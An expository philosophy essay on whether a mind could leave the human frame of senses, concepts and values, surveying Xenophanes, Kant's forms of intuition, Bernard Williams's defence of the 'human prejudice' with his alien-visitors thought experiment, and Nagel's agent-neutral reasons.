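# Whether minds can get outside the human frame, and what "better" could then mean

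## What the human frame is and what leaving it would mean

The human frame is the set of senses, feelings, concepts and values that a mind has because it is human. Humans see in colour and feel hunger and embarrassment. They sort the world into objects, causes and persons. They care about their children, their standing with other people and, often, the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind could get outside this frame or only stretch it.

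They also disagree about whether a mind that got out and lived in a thoroughly foreign way could have a better or worse life than a human one, or whether there would be no standard left for comparing them. People often answer this together with the question of whether escape is possible, but the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. Someone might think that escape is possible but that one way of living is better than another only relative to somebody's aims. Someone could also think that escape is impossible and still hold that some lives are better than others, whatever anyone wants.

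### Xenophanes and the horses

The idea that a mind's own nature shapes how it thinks about things is at least 2,500 years old. Xenophanes of Colophon was a travelling Greek poet of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes*, he is best remembered for criticising the idea of gods in human form. He remarked that Ethiopians gave their gods snub noses and black skin, while Thracians gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He also said that if horses, oxen and lions had hands and could draw, oxen would draw gods like oxen and "Horses would draw the figures of the gods as similar to horses" (as translated in Lesher (2009), *A Systematic Xenophanes?*).

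The horse in Xenophanes' remark would draw a horse-shaped god whatever the gods looked like, so its drawing is no evidence about them. The same goes for a human who draws a human-shaped god. Either drawing could still be right by luck, and Xenophanes did not conclude that there were no gods. He described one greatest god, "Not at all like mortals either in body or in thought", who sees, thinks and hears with the whole of himself and shakes all things by thought alone. He also held that nobody would ever know the sure truth about such matters. Lesher takes "sure truth" to mean what a person can confirm by first-hand experience, and mortals have no first-hand experience of what gods do.

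Xenophanes sets this god apart from mortals in thought, yet he has him see, hear and think, and says it would not be *seemly* for him to travel from place to place. Seeing and thinking are things humans do, and seemliness looks like a human standard. Xenophanes has removed the organs, the effort and the travelling, which arguably leaves a human mind without its limits. Much of the dispute about leaving the human frame is over whether anyone can do more than remove human features in this way.

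### Three things a mind might escape

"Leaving the human frame" could mean leaving human senses, human concepts or human values, and a mind could leave one without leaving the others.

A form of experience is a way a kind of creature perceives and feels, such as seeing in colour or locating things by echo. A clever creature that found its way by echo and had no eyes could still count its prey, expect effects to follow causes, and look after its young. Many of its concepts and some of its values would be familiar to humans, even though its form of experience would be foreign.

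For concepts, Xenophanes supplies a small case. His audience knew the rainbow as Iris, the messenger goddess, and he told them that it was a kind of cloud, "Purple, red, and greenish-yellow to behold". Anyone he persuaded went on seeing the same colours. They did not have to give up their reverence either, since Xenophanes himself urged people to pay the gods due honour. One concept changed, and the senses and values stayed put. (A cloud is of course as human a concept as a goddess. Leaving human concepts altogether would mean thinking without ones as basic as *cause* or *object*, and it is much less clear that any mind could.)

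Xenophanes also disparaged the honours that Greeks paid to athletes. A Greek who came to agree with him would see the same race and understand winning as well as before, but care less about it. A more extreme case would be a person with ordinary eyesight and an ordinary grasp of medicine for whom nobody's pain, including her own, is a reason to do anything. She would have left a large part of human values behind without perceiving or understanding anything new.

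A discovery about one part of the human frame settles little about the rest. A mind with very strange senses might have quite ordinary values, so inferring strange values from strange senses requires a further argument.

Leaving the frame also differs from widening it. A mind widens its frame when it adds a sense, a concept or a value and keeps what it already had. It leaves the frame when the old senses, concepts or values no longer determine what it can perceive, think or care about. Xenophanes, for example, widened his frame using ordinary human senses and reasoning. He argued that land and sea had mixed and separated over periods that no human had witnessed, based on reports of fossil fish and seals in the quarries of Syracuse and of other sea creatures in the rocks of Paros and Malta.

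The line between widening a frame and leaving it is not always sharp. A mind might widen its frame many times, keeping almost everything at each step, and still end up with very little of what it started with. It would be hard to say at which step it left. Adding something can also change what stays. Xenophanes wrote that if god had not made honey, people would think figs much sweeter than they do. Someone who tastes honey for the first time still has figs, but the figs now seem less sweet.

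### Kant on space, time and other minds

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, posed the question of escape in the form that later writers took up. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he starts from *sensibility*, the mind's capacity to receive objects by being affected by them. Sensibility provides what he calls *intuitions*, or direct awareness of particular things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* gives the example of a person looking at a computer screen, who is having an intuition of it.

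Kant removes from our awareness of a body everything that thought contributes, such as substance and force, and everything that sensation contributes, such as hardness and colour. Extension and shape remain, and he argues that these come from us. To experience things as outside us and beside one another, we must already be placing them in space, so we cannot have learned of space from such experiences. We can think of a space with nothing in it, but we cannot represent there being no space. Geometry also holds necessarily, whereas from experience we could learn only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions. He concludes that space is the form of our outer sense and time the form of our inner sense, and that neither belongs to things as they are in themselves. We can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint". Mathematicians after Kant worked out consistent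 geometries unlike the one he had in mind, so his argument from geometry now carries less weight, but the other two arguments do not depend on it.

Kant writes that we cannot judge whether the intuitions of other thinking beings are bound by the same conditions as ours. He later adds that all finite thinking beings may necessarily agree with humans in this respect, though we cannot tell. Some readers have taken him to assert that other forms of sensibility are possible, but Gomes, Moore and Stephenson argue in *On the Necessity of the Categories* that this is a mistake, and the passages seem to support them. The idea of a sensibility without space and time contains no contradiction, so Kant need not be agnostic about that, but he is agnostic about whether a being with such a sensibility could really exist. When we talk about alien minds, it is easy to mistake being unable to rule something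 out for knowing that it could happen, which is a good deal stronger.

Kant also sets a demanding standard for a different form. He includes only space and time in the form of sensibility, and treats colours, sounds and tastes as mere sensations, which may differ even from one person to the next. The echo-locating creature is still close to humans by this standard, since it presumably hears its prey at some distance and in some direction. A mind could be very foreign by everyday standards and still share everything that Kant thinks humans bring to perception.

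Kant's view of concepts is less clear. He holds that human thinking depends on twelve basic concepts, the *categories*, which include cause and substance. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that they extend further than space and time do, to the objects of any sensible intuition, "like or unlike ours". This extra reach is of little use to us, because a concept without a corresponding intuition is empty. He adds that we do not yet know anything about an object if we describe it only by what it is not (not extended, not in time), and much the same objection applies to Xenophanes' account of god.

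Other finite thinkers might not have to use the categories, even though the categories apply to whatever those thinkers perceive. Gomes and Stephenson point out in *The Analytic of Concepts* that a different set of basic concepts might fit the same objects. Kant seems to derive the categories from what judging is in general, which suggests that any being that judges would need them. But he also says that we can't explain why we have just these categories, any more than we can explain why space and time are our only forms of intuition. Gomes and colleagues conclude that neither Kant's texts nor the wider structure of his system settles the matter.

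Kant makes no such allowance for morality. In the *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals* he writes that the command not to lie holds for other rational beings as well as for humans. In another translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals (Part 2)*, he asks what right we would have to revere something as a law for every rational nature if it perhaps holds only under "the contingent conditions of humanity". His claim covers only the moral law, not everything humans value. Desires can vary between kinds of beings, but he thinks the moral law's authority does not depend on them.

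Kant thus gives a different answer for each part of the frame, which is a reason to keep the parts separate. There is, however, an argument in Kantian terms that ties two of them back together. Gomes and Stephenson, in *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories*, set it out for all "discursive cognizers", finite beings that need both senses and concepts in order to know anything:

1. All such beings are subject to the moral law.
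2. Any such being that is subject to the moral law is free.
3. Any such being that is free has the concept of freedom.
4. Having the concept of freedom requires having the concept of causation.
5. Having the concept of causation requires having all the categories.

It follows that every finite thinker shares our basic concepts. If this is right, no finite mind could think without human categories, partly because of morality. The argument depends mostly on its opening premise, that morality binds every rational being. The rest gives no support to a reader who doubts that premise, and several of the philosophers who deny that minds can escape the human frame do doubt it. The argument also gives a special kind of support. Kant distinguishes evidence that a claim is true from practical grounds, which concern what we have to accept in order to act as we should. Gomes and Stephenson note that if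 even one premise rests on practical grounds, so does the conclusion. The conclusion would then be a poor guide for predicting what an alien thinker would be like.

### Contingent, arbitrary and mistaken

Kant contrasts the moral law with the contingent conditions of humanity, and the word "contingent" causes a lot of confusion. A feature of a mind is *contingent* if neither reason nor the nature of minds in general requires it. A contingent feature can still be one that no human can do without. Space and time would be features of this kind if there could be thinkers who perceived without them.

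"Contingent" does not mean "arbitrary" or "mistaken", though people often hear it that way. A woman who grew up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese, but she would probably speak Norwegian if her parents had moved to Oslo before she was born, so her language is contingent. It is not arbitrary for her to go on speaking Portuguese, because her friends understand it and her jokes work in it. Nor is Portuguese a mistake, since a language can't be true or false. Gomes and Stephenson make a related point about Kant's categories. Even if Kant leaves room for thinkers with different categories, ours cannot be entirely arbitrary, because they must at least be necessary to us as humans. Otherwise we would have no reason to expect all humans to share them.

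Something is mistaken only if it gets a fact wrong. The horse's drawing of gods is contingent on who is drawing, but it is mistaken only if gods don't look like that. The contingency removes a reason to be confident in a belief about gods. The inference is less straightforward for values, because philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact for a value to get wrong. If there is none, learning that human values are contingent could not show that they are false, though it might still change how firmly people hold them.

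### Better for what?

A woman waters her tomatoes with a can every evening. Her neighbour tells her that a hose with small holes and a timer would be better. "Better for what?" she asks. He says it would get water to the roots with less work, and she agrees. But she likes the half hour outside, and the hose is worse for that. Once they have said which aim they mean, they no longer disagree about the hose.

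The neighbours might then argue about whether saving work matters more than spending the evening in the garden. She can ask again what it matters more for. If he says "for a good life", they may find that they have different lives in mind. A *project* is a lasting aim or commitment that gives an agent reasons to act, and one thing is *better for a project* than another when it serves that aim more fully. If the neighbours have different projects, each can be right about what is better for their own. To say that one of them still has the better life, they would need the idea of something being *better full stop*, meaning better without reference to any aim, kind of thing or point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether that phrase means anything.

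Neighbours rarely have to ask "better for what?" because they share many aims, and one of these usually settles the matter. Xenophanes could say that mortals, by seeking, "discover something better" without saying for what. Lesher reads the line as saying that human understanding comes from inquiry, and doubts that it expresses faith in human progress. On that reading, "better" means better as understanding, which Xenophanes's listeners presumably wanted. A human and a mind outside the human frame might have no such aim in common.

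Philosophers have taken at least five positions on these questions:

- Bernard Williams held that nobody can judge human values from outside human life.
- Others hold that reason can find values which any mind could recognise, whatever its senses or its history.
- Some think that humans can extend their experience from within, gaining new forms of it while keeping the ones they have.
- Reza Negarestani, who adapts Kant, holds that reason can rebuild the bodily, linguistic and social conditions that shape human thought.
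- And some hold that what is better always depends on the projects of some agent.

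## The view that human values cannot be judged from outside human life

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that people can criticise human values only by drawing on other human values. His fullest defence of this view is the posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). The "prejudice" is the habit of giving human beings special consideration because they are human. Critics call this habit *speciesism*, to liken it to racism, but Williams defends it. His argument is only about values, not the rest of the human frame. He is willing to imagine minds with very different bodies and histories, and he allows that humans might share some arguments with them.

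### Important to whom?

Some Renaissance writers praised human beings as the most perfect creatures in the world, while Martin Luther thought them hideously fallen. Williams points out that both views give humans great importance in the scheme of things, since on Luther's view the fall of man is a central concern of God's. He finds the same assumption in people who look at the size of the universe and conclude that human life hardly matters. They still believe in a cosmic scale of importance, and they place humans near the bottom of it. (He suspects Bertrand Russell of this. Frank Ramsey remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

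Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge how important human lives are. If he is right, they are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, just as a pupil whose school sets no exams has neither passed nor failed. Human lives are still important to human beings, and someone who puts humans first need not claim more than that.

Williams does little to prove that there is no cosmic point of view. He mostly treats the idea as a relic of a time when people thought the world was enchanted, which a religious reader will not accept. Moral realists have a different complaint. They hold that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks or wants, but they don't usually believe that the universe has a point of view. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, makes this complaint in a 2010 essay, saying that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad,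 and that this involves no supernatural entity or cosmic order. Grau (2016) quotes the essay at length in *A Sensible Speciesism?* while defending Williams.

Grau replies that Savulescu simply asserts that there are reasons of this kind. Williams had argued elsewhere that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates her. Grau adds that if there were reasons independent of anyone's motivation, some of them might be reasons to care about humanity. Both replies seem fair, but they leave a gap in Williams's essay. The absence of a judge outside human life doesn't show that nothing is better in an absolute sense. To reach that conclusion, Williams needs his separate argument about reasons.

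### "It's a human being"

Critics of speciesism say that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams answers that, in practice, racists seldom offered race alone as a reason. They discriminated without explaining themselves until someone challenged them, and then they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people. These claims helped to keep the system going.

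When people who favour humans hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking what those inside are like. They state this preference openly, for instance when they talk of human rights, and they don't usually justify it with further facts. Williams doubts that further facts would help. Humans have language, literature and technology, but it isn't clear why this should make it all right to eat a cow and not a person. Someone could say that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for other things to, but this again assumes a cosmic scale of value. Humans might not even come top of that scale, since the spread and variety of insects is, in Williams's view, as spectacular as anything in evolution.

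The best-known alternative comes from Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher. Singer thinks that killing is more serious when the victim is a *person*, roughly a self-aware being that sees itself as continuing over time. One has to check this case by case. An embryo is not a person, and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because we value it, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. But if self-awareness is simply better, whether or not we value it, Singer's view also depends on the cosmic scale.

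Savulescu objects that the contrast with racism is an accident of history, because a racist could drop the excuses and treat race as a reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a fact about us can be contingent and still be fundamental. This saves the description, but Savulescu's racist remains a problem. His attitude would have the same structure that Williams finds in concern for humans, and nobody would think better of him for it. Williams concedes that the difference in structure doesn't prove that the human preference is innocent. The contrast supports the more modest conclusion that running out of further reasons is not by itself a sign of prejudice, since Singer will also run out of them when asked why suffering matters.

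### The ideal observer

Singer thinks that suffering is, roughly, what ultimately matters, and that persons deserve special attention because they can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often explain the impartiality of such a view by describing an *ideal observer*, an imaginary figure who knows everything and favours nobody. In the simplest version, he wants as little suffering as possible. Ordinary people feel much more for those close to them than for strangers and animals, whereas the ideal observer takes on all suffering equally. Utilitarians hope that we can correct this bias by thinking about what he would want.

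One of Williams's objections is that it's unclear what the observer's wishes have to do with us. Much of the suffering he sees is animals hurting other animals, so it looks as if we should be policing nature. Utilitarians answer that we have better uses for our time. Williams thinks this is a feeble excuse for a more basic reaction, that the whole idea is crazy. By contrast, Jeff McMahan, another critic of speciesism, wrote in a 2010 newspaper article that Grau quotes that he was inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

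Williams's more fundamental objection is that utilitarians have not thought about what the observer's position would be like. The suffering of every creature would have to be as vivid to him as his own, and as closely tied to his reasons for acting. Williams says that a human who managed this for even a few seconds would find it an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who then let it guide them would annihilate the planet if they could. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a bias we should try to correct.

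Singer and Savulescu reply that Williams argues against a weak version of the opposing view. They say an observer who felt all the world's pleasure as well as its suffering would find plenty worth keeping, and Singer points out that he has never believed only suffering counts. Grau thinks Williams simplified on purpose, and that an observer at all like us would be in such torment that the pleasures would hardly console him. Grau compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one small child.

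This defence assumes that the observer must be like us, which a utilitarian can deny. A triage nurse could not keep working if she felt the pain of everyone in the waiting room, but she can still be right to treat the worst injuries first. For that, she only needs to know how badly people are hurt. Williams is probably right that nobody could care equally about all suffering and stay sane, but that doesn't settle whether all suffering counts equally.

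He also argues, without relying on the nightmare, that the sympathy utilitarians want to extend to all creatures is already a human disposition, which is why people call it "humane". He thinks we can extend it to animals, and have reasons to, but that we do so as part of human life and without permission from outside it. Singer could agree about where sympathy comes from and still deny that its origin limits how far it should extend.

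### The visitors

Animals cannot ask humans to justify themselves, so our only moral question about them is how we should treat them. At the end of his essay, Williams imagines intelligent creatures from another planet of whom this would not be true. They live by rules they understand, and humans can talk with them to some extent.

He thinks some versions of the story are easy. If the visitors want to eat us, we defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to debate their rights. The choice is also fairly easy if they have come to help and we can recognise what they do as help.

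In a harder version, the visitors are kind but disgusting. Their faces crawl with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally significant and our disgust is not. Williams asks what we should say if the disgust never wears off, and if the visitors gently aim to make the rest of the world what we would call more disgusting too. Humans and visitors might agree on every moral principle and still be unable to live together. The best they could do might be a non-aggression pact, with each side keeping its distance.

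In another version, the visitors look pleasant enough, are very reasonable, and have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They have learned that too much pride in one's species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split over this. The *collaborators* think the visitors are right in principle, and he suspects utilitarians will be among them. The *resisters* organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity".

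Williams compares the resisters to people defending a threatened culture, such as Basque culture. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, which is an ethical idea, and he argues that we already use the same idea whenever we favour a creature because it is human. We rarely have to spell it out, because no other animal on earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

He then asks whether anyone could get beyond this loyalty. The collaborators need arguments that other humans can follow, but non-humans might be able to follow them too, and presumably the visitors accept them. For the sake of argument, Williams allows the Kantian idea that some moral principles hold for every rational being. If humans and visitors have to live together, such principles might not protect human peculiarities, and might not even require the visitors to tolerate them. In that case, he says, the collaborators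 must be right.

The visitors, who know our history and are fair-minded, might go further and decide that humans will never give up their prejudices and that things here will not improve until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that they would decide this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But if the collaborators were reluctant to agree, he does not see how they could be sure that this wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

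He ends there because he thinks the collaborators have no arguments left. They have promised to rely only on principles the visitors share, and in this story those principles seem to support getting rid of us. A person can still choose whether to identify with human beings, but she can't settle that choice by appealing to a neutral principle.

Singer, in a reply that Grau quotes, says that the courageous answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find our removal necessary, but he says that if one did, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Savulescu defends resistance on the grounds that self-interest can give people reasons of its own, which may sometimes outweigh their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal morality could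 *morally* justify resisting.

Singer's answer is consistent, and Williams gives no argument that it is false. Williams expects readers to recoil from it, but Singer himself does not. The story has more force for the many people who feel sure that humans would be entitled to resist, because they need a principle that justifies resistance. Loyalty to the species is one candidate, but a ban on killing the innocent or a right of self-defence would do as well, and either could protect the visitors too. Someone who accepts either principle can justify resisting extermination without any special attachment to humans. So the final case seems to be mainly a problem for people who judge actions only by their results. These two principles are harder to apply to the milder case, in which the visitors painlessly remove our peculiarities and leave us alive.

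### Which loyalties, and to whom?

One objection to loyalty to one's species is that a racist could defend loyalty to his race in the same way. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a rescuer on a pier who can save either two strangers drowning on one side or one person drowning on the other. If the one person is her brother, common sense allows her to save him, but she has no justification for choosing someone who merely shares her race or sex. The paper concludes that partiality requires an attachment that is valuable in some way, and that belonging to the same group isn't enough.

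Williams doesn't think every group loyalty is good. He mentions the lies, coercion and violence that often go with ethnic loyalty, and he grants that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals. But he offers no test for telling good loyalties from bad ones. The visitors make the lack of a test more awkward. One of his reasons for separating speciesism from racism was that the victims of racism can speak for themselves and animals never will. But the visitors can speak for themselves, and Williams himself compares resisting them to defending an ethnic group. He could reply that a lot depends on what people are expected to do out of loyalty, since refusing to let a kind visitor take over one's culture is very different from refusing to pull him out of the water.

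Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks that if we discovered that half of the people around us were made of silicon, we wouldn't much mind, and he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that we would go on counting the silicon people as human, because the idea of a human being that we use in ethics is an everyday one, much older than genetics. Patrone (2013, *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*) likewise takes Williams to mean more than a biological category by "human".

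Grau supports the everyday idea with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond: people do not eat their dead. A corpse has no self-awareness and cannot suffer, so Singer's criteria don't easily explain the practice. McMahan admits that such customs are hard to justify on a view like his, and asks whether this counts against the view or against the customs. The example shows fairly clearly that people care about humans as such, but the existence of a custom doesn't settle McMahan's question of whether they should. In a later paper, *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), Diamond argues that some critics, including Singer and McMahan, have misunderstood Williams, and she reads his essay together with his wider criticisms of moral theory.

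The everyday idea of a human being has blurred edges, which matters for beings that humans might create by altering themselves. Savulescu accepts that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Williams warned that hopes of self-improvement can come close to self-hatred, at least when people want to justify every aspect of humanity by some higher standard. Pugh and colleagues answer that improving something is different from replacing it and needn't express hatred of what is already there. They also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have a reason to preserve human beings because "they are us". A family might keep an old table for similar reasons when it could easily buy a new one. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh such reasons, and Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality for humanity can at most set limits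 on enhancement. Those limits would be hard to set if each generation changed itself a little and still thought of itself as human.

### Shared physics and unshared ethics

Visitors who had crossed space would presumably know some physics, and much of it might agree with ours. Williams explained in an earlier book, *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), why he would not expect the same of their ethics. His explanation relies on the idea of *convergence*, in which different minds reach the same conclusions by thinking well from different starting points. Investigators in science might converge because their answers describe how things are. Williams thinks we cannot hope for this in ethics, at least at a high level of generality. Everyone might still come to agree about ethics, perhaps because one culture had absorbed the others, but in his view the facts would not have guided them to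 that agreement.

In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Hilary Putnam sets out the metaphysics behind this contrast and then attacks it. Williams's *absolute conception* is a picture of the world that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of whoever holds it. It would include mass and charge but leave out green, since investigators with different eyes might have no use for that concept. Williams accepts that we know grass is green, but thinks we know it from a local perspective. He says something similar about words like "cruel" and "chaste", which both describe and evaluate. Members of a traditional society can know that someone is chaste, although outsiders who don't share the concerns behind the word cannot use it as they do.

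Williams thinks ethical words are less secure than colour words. Human biology fixes the interests that colour words serve, so learning that green depends on human perception doesn't stop anyone using the word. The concerns behind "chaste" differ between societies, and people who notice this may lose confidence in the word. In *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, Thomas explains the contrast by saying that science helps us find our way around a single physical world, while ethics structures many ways of living.

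Putnam doubts that even colour is local in the way Williams needs. He argues that a green surface is one that reflects relatively little red light, which would be true of the surface even if nobody could see it. His more serious objection is that the absolute conception cannot explain what Williams wants it to explain. Williams wants it to account for how science came to know the world and for local perspectives, somewhat as optics explains why a man looks tiny from the top of a hill. But Putnam argues that physics can only predict that people will make certain marks and noises. It cannot show that the noises are *about* anything, or that some of them are true. Williams partly admits this when he writes that the absolute conception will help to explain such things to us, though not necessarily to alien investigators. Putnam asks whether the absolute conception then exists only from our local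 perspective.

Putnam also argues that science and ethics are too entangled for Williams to treat them so differently. The Aztecs sacrificed people because they believed supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. Williams can call this belief false, but he thinks there is no point in condemning a way of life so distant from ours. Putnam asks why we may reject the belief but not the practice based on it.

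The Aztec example weakens Williams's position less than Putnam suggests. Once the belief has gone, we can call the sacrifices wrong if we also hold that people should not kill without need, and the Aztecs may have held that too. Williams allows this kind of criticism, which comes from inside human life, though it counts against his reluctance to judge distant societies. The objection about explanation is harder to answer, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to judge human values from outside. If Putnam is right, science doesn't have an outside view either, so ethics looks no worse than science but still has no external standard.

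### Whether people can live with it

Williams often criticised moral theories for alienating people from their projects. Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, argues that Williams's own view has the same effect. Suppose a woman is loyal to an old friend. From the inside, she thinks the friend deserves her loyalty. To look at it from the outside, she has to justify it to an imagined person who shares some of her values but not this attachment. This is a much smaller step than taking what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, which Williams thought a fiction. Even so, the history of the friendship will not persuade the imagined person. The woman can say that loyalty supports other good things, but this shows only that it is good for her to be loyal, not that her friend deserves it.

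The two kinds of justification can conflict. Smyth borrows an example from the philosopher Edward Craig in which frightened people set up a king to save them from early and violent death. When a rebellion breaks out, the king orders them to fight. If they are loyal only because he protects them from such a death, they should refuse, since they now face it by fighting for him. The arrangement works only if they don't think about its purpose when he gives the order.

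In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams wrote that ethical thought "has no chance of being everything it seems". Smyth takes him to mean that a gap between what ethical thought seems to be and what it is opens whenever people reflect on their commitments, whatever theory they hold. If so, it's hard to see why the gap should count against utilitarianism in particular. Smyth adds that Williams's last book has the same problem, because it justifies truthfulness from outside, by relating it to science, democracy and other things that people value.

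The charge applies to *The Human Prejudice* as well. Before reading it, someone who hears about the burning building thinks only that there are people inside. Afterwards she may also think that human lives matter only to humans, and that her alarm expresses loyalty to her species. Smyth has little evidence on whether this would make her slower to help. His main real-life case is a book in which Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend a form of utilitarianism that only a few people should know about. They admit that they arguably should not have written the chapter on secrecy, but they published it anyway. Smyth takes this to show that they had to set aside the outside perspective to go on with work they love, but it also suggests that people can set it aside fairly easily.

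Smyth thinks Williams's only remedy is to go back to living from the inside. He adds that utilitarians need that perspective too, because they have to begin by judging that suffering is bad, and nobody can make that judgement while suspending it to ask what justifies it. If he is right, Singer's criticism of the human prejudice begins with a judgement from the inside, as Williams's defence does. But a judgement that humans make from the inside need not be one that only humans could make, since the visitors might also think that suffering is bad.

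## The view that reason finds values any mind could recognise

Suffering seems bad to the sufferer, even without a theory of value. Some philosophers think a mind can start from a judgement like this, made within its own life, and reason its way to conclusions that any other mind ought to accept. If they are right, Williams's visitors and the humans they meet could share some values that aren't specific to either species. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, tries to reach such conclusions by stepping back from his own point of view. Henry Sidgwick relies on a principle he finds self-evident. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, asks what anyone has to accept in order to act at all.

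### Stepping back

Nagel set out his method in his lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) and later in his book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). To get a more objective view, a person steps back from the view she has and forms a new conception of the world that includes her old view and explains why things looked that way to her. For example, someone who watches the sun cross the sky can come to think of herself as standing on a turning planet, from which the sun would appear to move. She can then step back from the new view in the same way, and so on.

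Nagel thinks physics developed as people realised that they perceive things because those things act on their bodies, and that the properties responsible need not resemble the way the things look or feel. Stepping back from appearances leads to what Williams called the absolute conception, and Nagel credits him with an excellent account of it. Nagel says creatures with quite different senses could share this conception, as long as they were rational and could handle numbers.

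Physics leaves out how things look and taste, but those experiences are real. Nagel thinks we can be objective about minds too, provided we don't treat them as physical objects. Each of us learns to think of our own point of view as one among many. We can extend this idea to animals whose experiences we can't imagine, and we might work out the structure of a sense we lack by studying creatures that have it.

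Nagel argues that however much we learned about a cockroach's sense of taste, we still would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He makes the same point with his better-known example of the bat. He suspects that the gulf may be even wider for values and forms of life. He concludes that nobody can grasp some parts of reality except from the inside, and that we have to accept that any objective account is incomplete. He still thinks such an account is worth extending, because we have no other way to learn about the world beyond how it appears to us.

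Someone who steps back from her values is looking for new values rather than new facts. She asks what reasons she and other people have, without taking anyone's particular values for granted. One possible answer is that they have none, because nothing matters when seen from no particular point of view. Nagel thinks this answer is tempting only if we forget that the detached thinker can use the way things matter to particular people as evidence. When he steps back himself, he finds too many values, coming from every life at once. His account also answers part of Williams's complaint about cosmic importance, since a human being, not the universe, is doing the detached thinking.

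The method doesn't show which values will survive. Nagel admits that people can only think of hypotheses and ask which is most reasonable. Williams remarked in his review, *A Passion for the Beyond*, that Nagel's book offers a unified approach to the largest questions of philosophy, not answers to them.

### Is pain bad for everyone?

Nagel's answer about pain depends on a distinction he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A reason is *agent-relative* if stating it in general terms requires referring to the person who has it, and *agent-neutral* if it doesn't. If everyone has a reason to promote their own interests, those reasons are agent-relative. When something would benefit Jones and harm Smith, Jones has a reason to want it to happen and Smith has a reason to want it not to. If there is a reason to reduce the misery in the world, it is agent-neutral, and Jones and Smith both have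 it.

It is hard to deny that someone has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove, but it is less obvious that anyone else has a reason to want it kept off. Nagel argues that if pain is bad only in the agent-relative way, giving reasons only to the person who feels it, then he has to hold the peculiar belief that he has a reason to take aspirin for his headache but that there is no reason for him to have any. He also imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why his groaning neighbour's pain should give him a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful, and its awfulness is the reason to want it relieved.

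Nagel admits that he finds this self-evident and so has trouble finding anything more certain to support it, but he offers some considerations. Wanting a burn to stop hurting isn't a personal project, since nobody has to decide or be taught to want it. The sufferer wants the pain to stop because it is bad, rather than making it bad by wanting it to stop. Nagel thinks we would need a remarkable excuse to conclude that the pain doesn't matter from any point of view but the sufferer's. We might have one if pain turned out to play an essential part in some good cosmic order, or if someone proved that there are no agent-neutral values, but he thinks nobody has shown either.

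Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel assumes the point in dispute. The awfulness of a pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop only if awfulness is itself agent-neutral. The man in the hospital bed could agree that his neighbour's pain is as awful as his own, but hold that it is awful only for the neighbour.

Part of *The View from Nowhere* can serve as a reply. When Nagel is in pain, he objects to the experience itself, and the thought that it is *his* plays no part in what is bad about it. So when he steps back from his own point of view, he has no reference to himself to remove from the objection, and he judges that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

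This seems a fair description of severe pain, but a thought can be about one person without containing the word "I". A driver who thinks "turn left here" doesn't mention herself, yet the instruction is only for her. So Carlson's objection seems to stand as a point of logic. Nagel could accept that, because he claimed only that the selfish patient is unreasonable, not that he contradicts himself. Most people would probably agree about the patient. A very different mind might not find the same things unreasonable, so it is harder to say whether it would agree.

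### Reasons that stay personal

Nagel does not think that all reasons are like this. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise that may be as strong as his reason to get rid of a headache, but other people have very little reason to care whether he practises. He says he would have to be deranged to think it mattered impersonally that he could play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart. It matters slightly whether he ends up frustrated, because frustration is unpleasant, but pleasure was not his aim in playing.

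Nagel's rough explanation is that people adopt an ambition, whereas pain is forced on them. Outsiders can understand why the sonatas give him reasons without having those reasons themselves. But they have some reason to care whether he is free to choose his ambitions and has the means to pursue them, since people need freedom whatever they want to do with it. Some values may be inaccessible even to a sympathetic outsider. Nagel doesn't think people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, for example, but he finds their values completely alien and hopes he always will.

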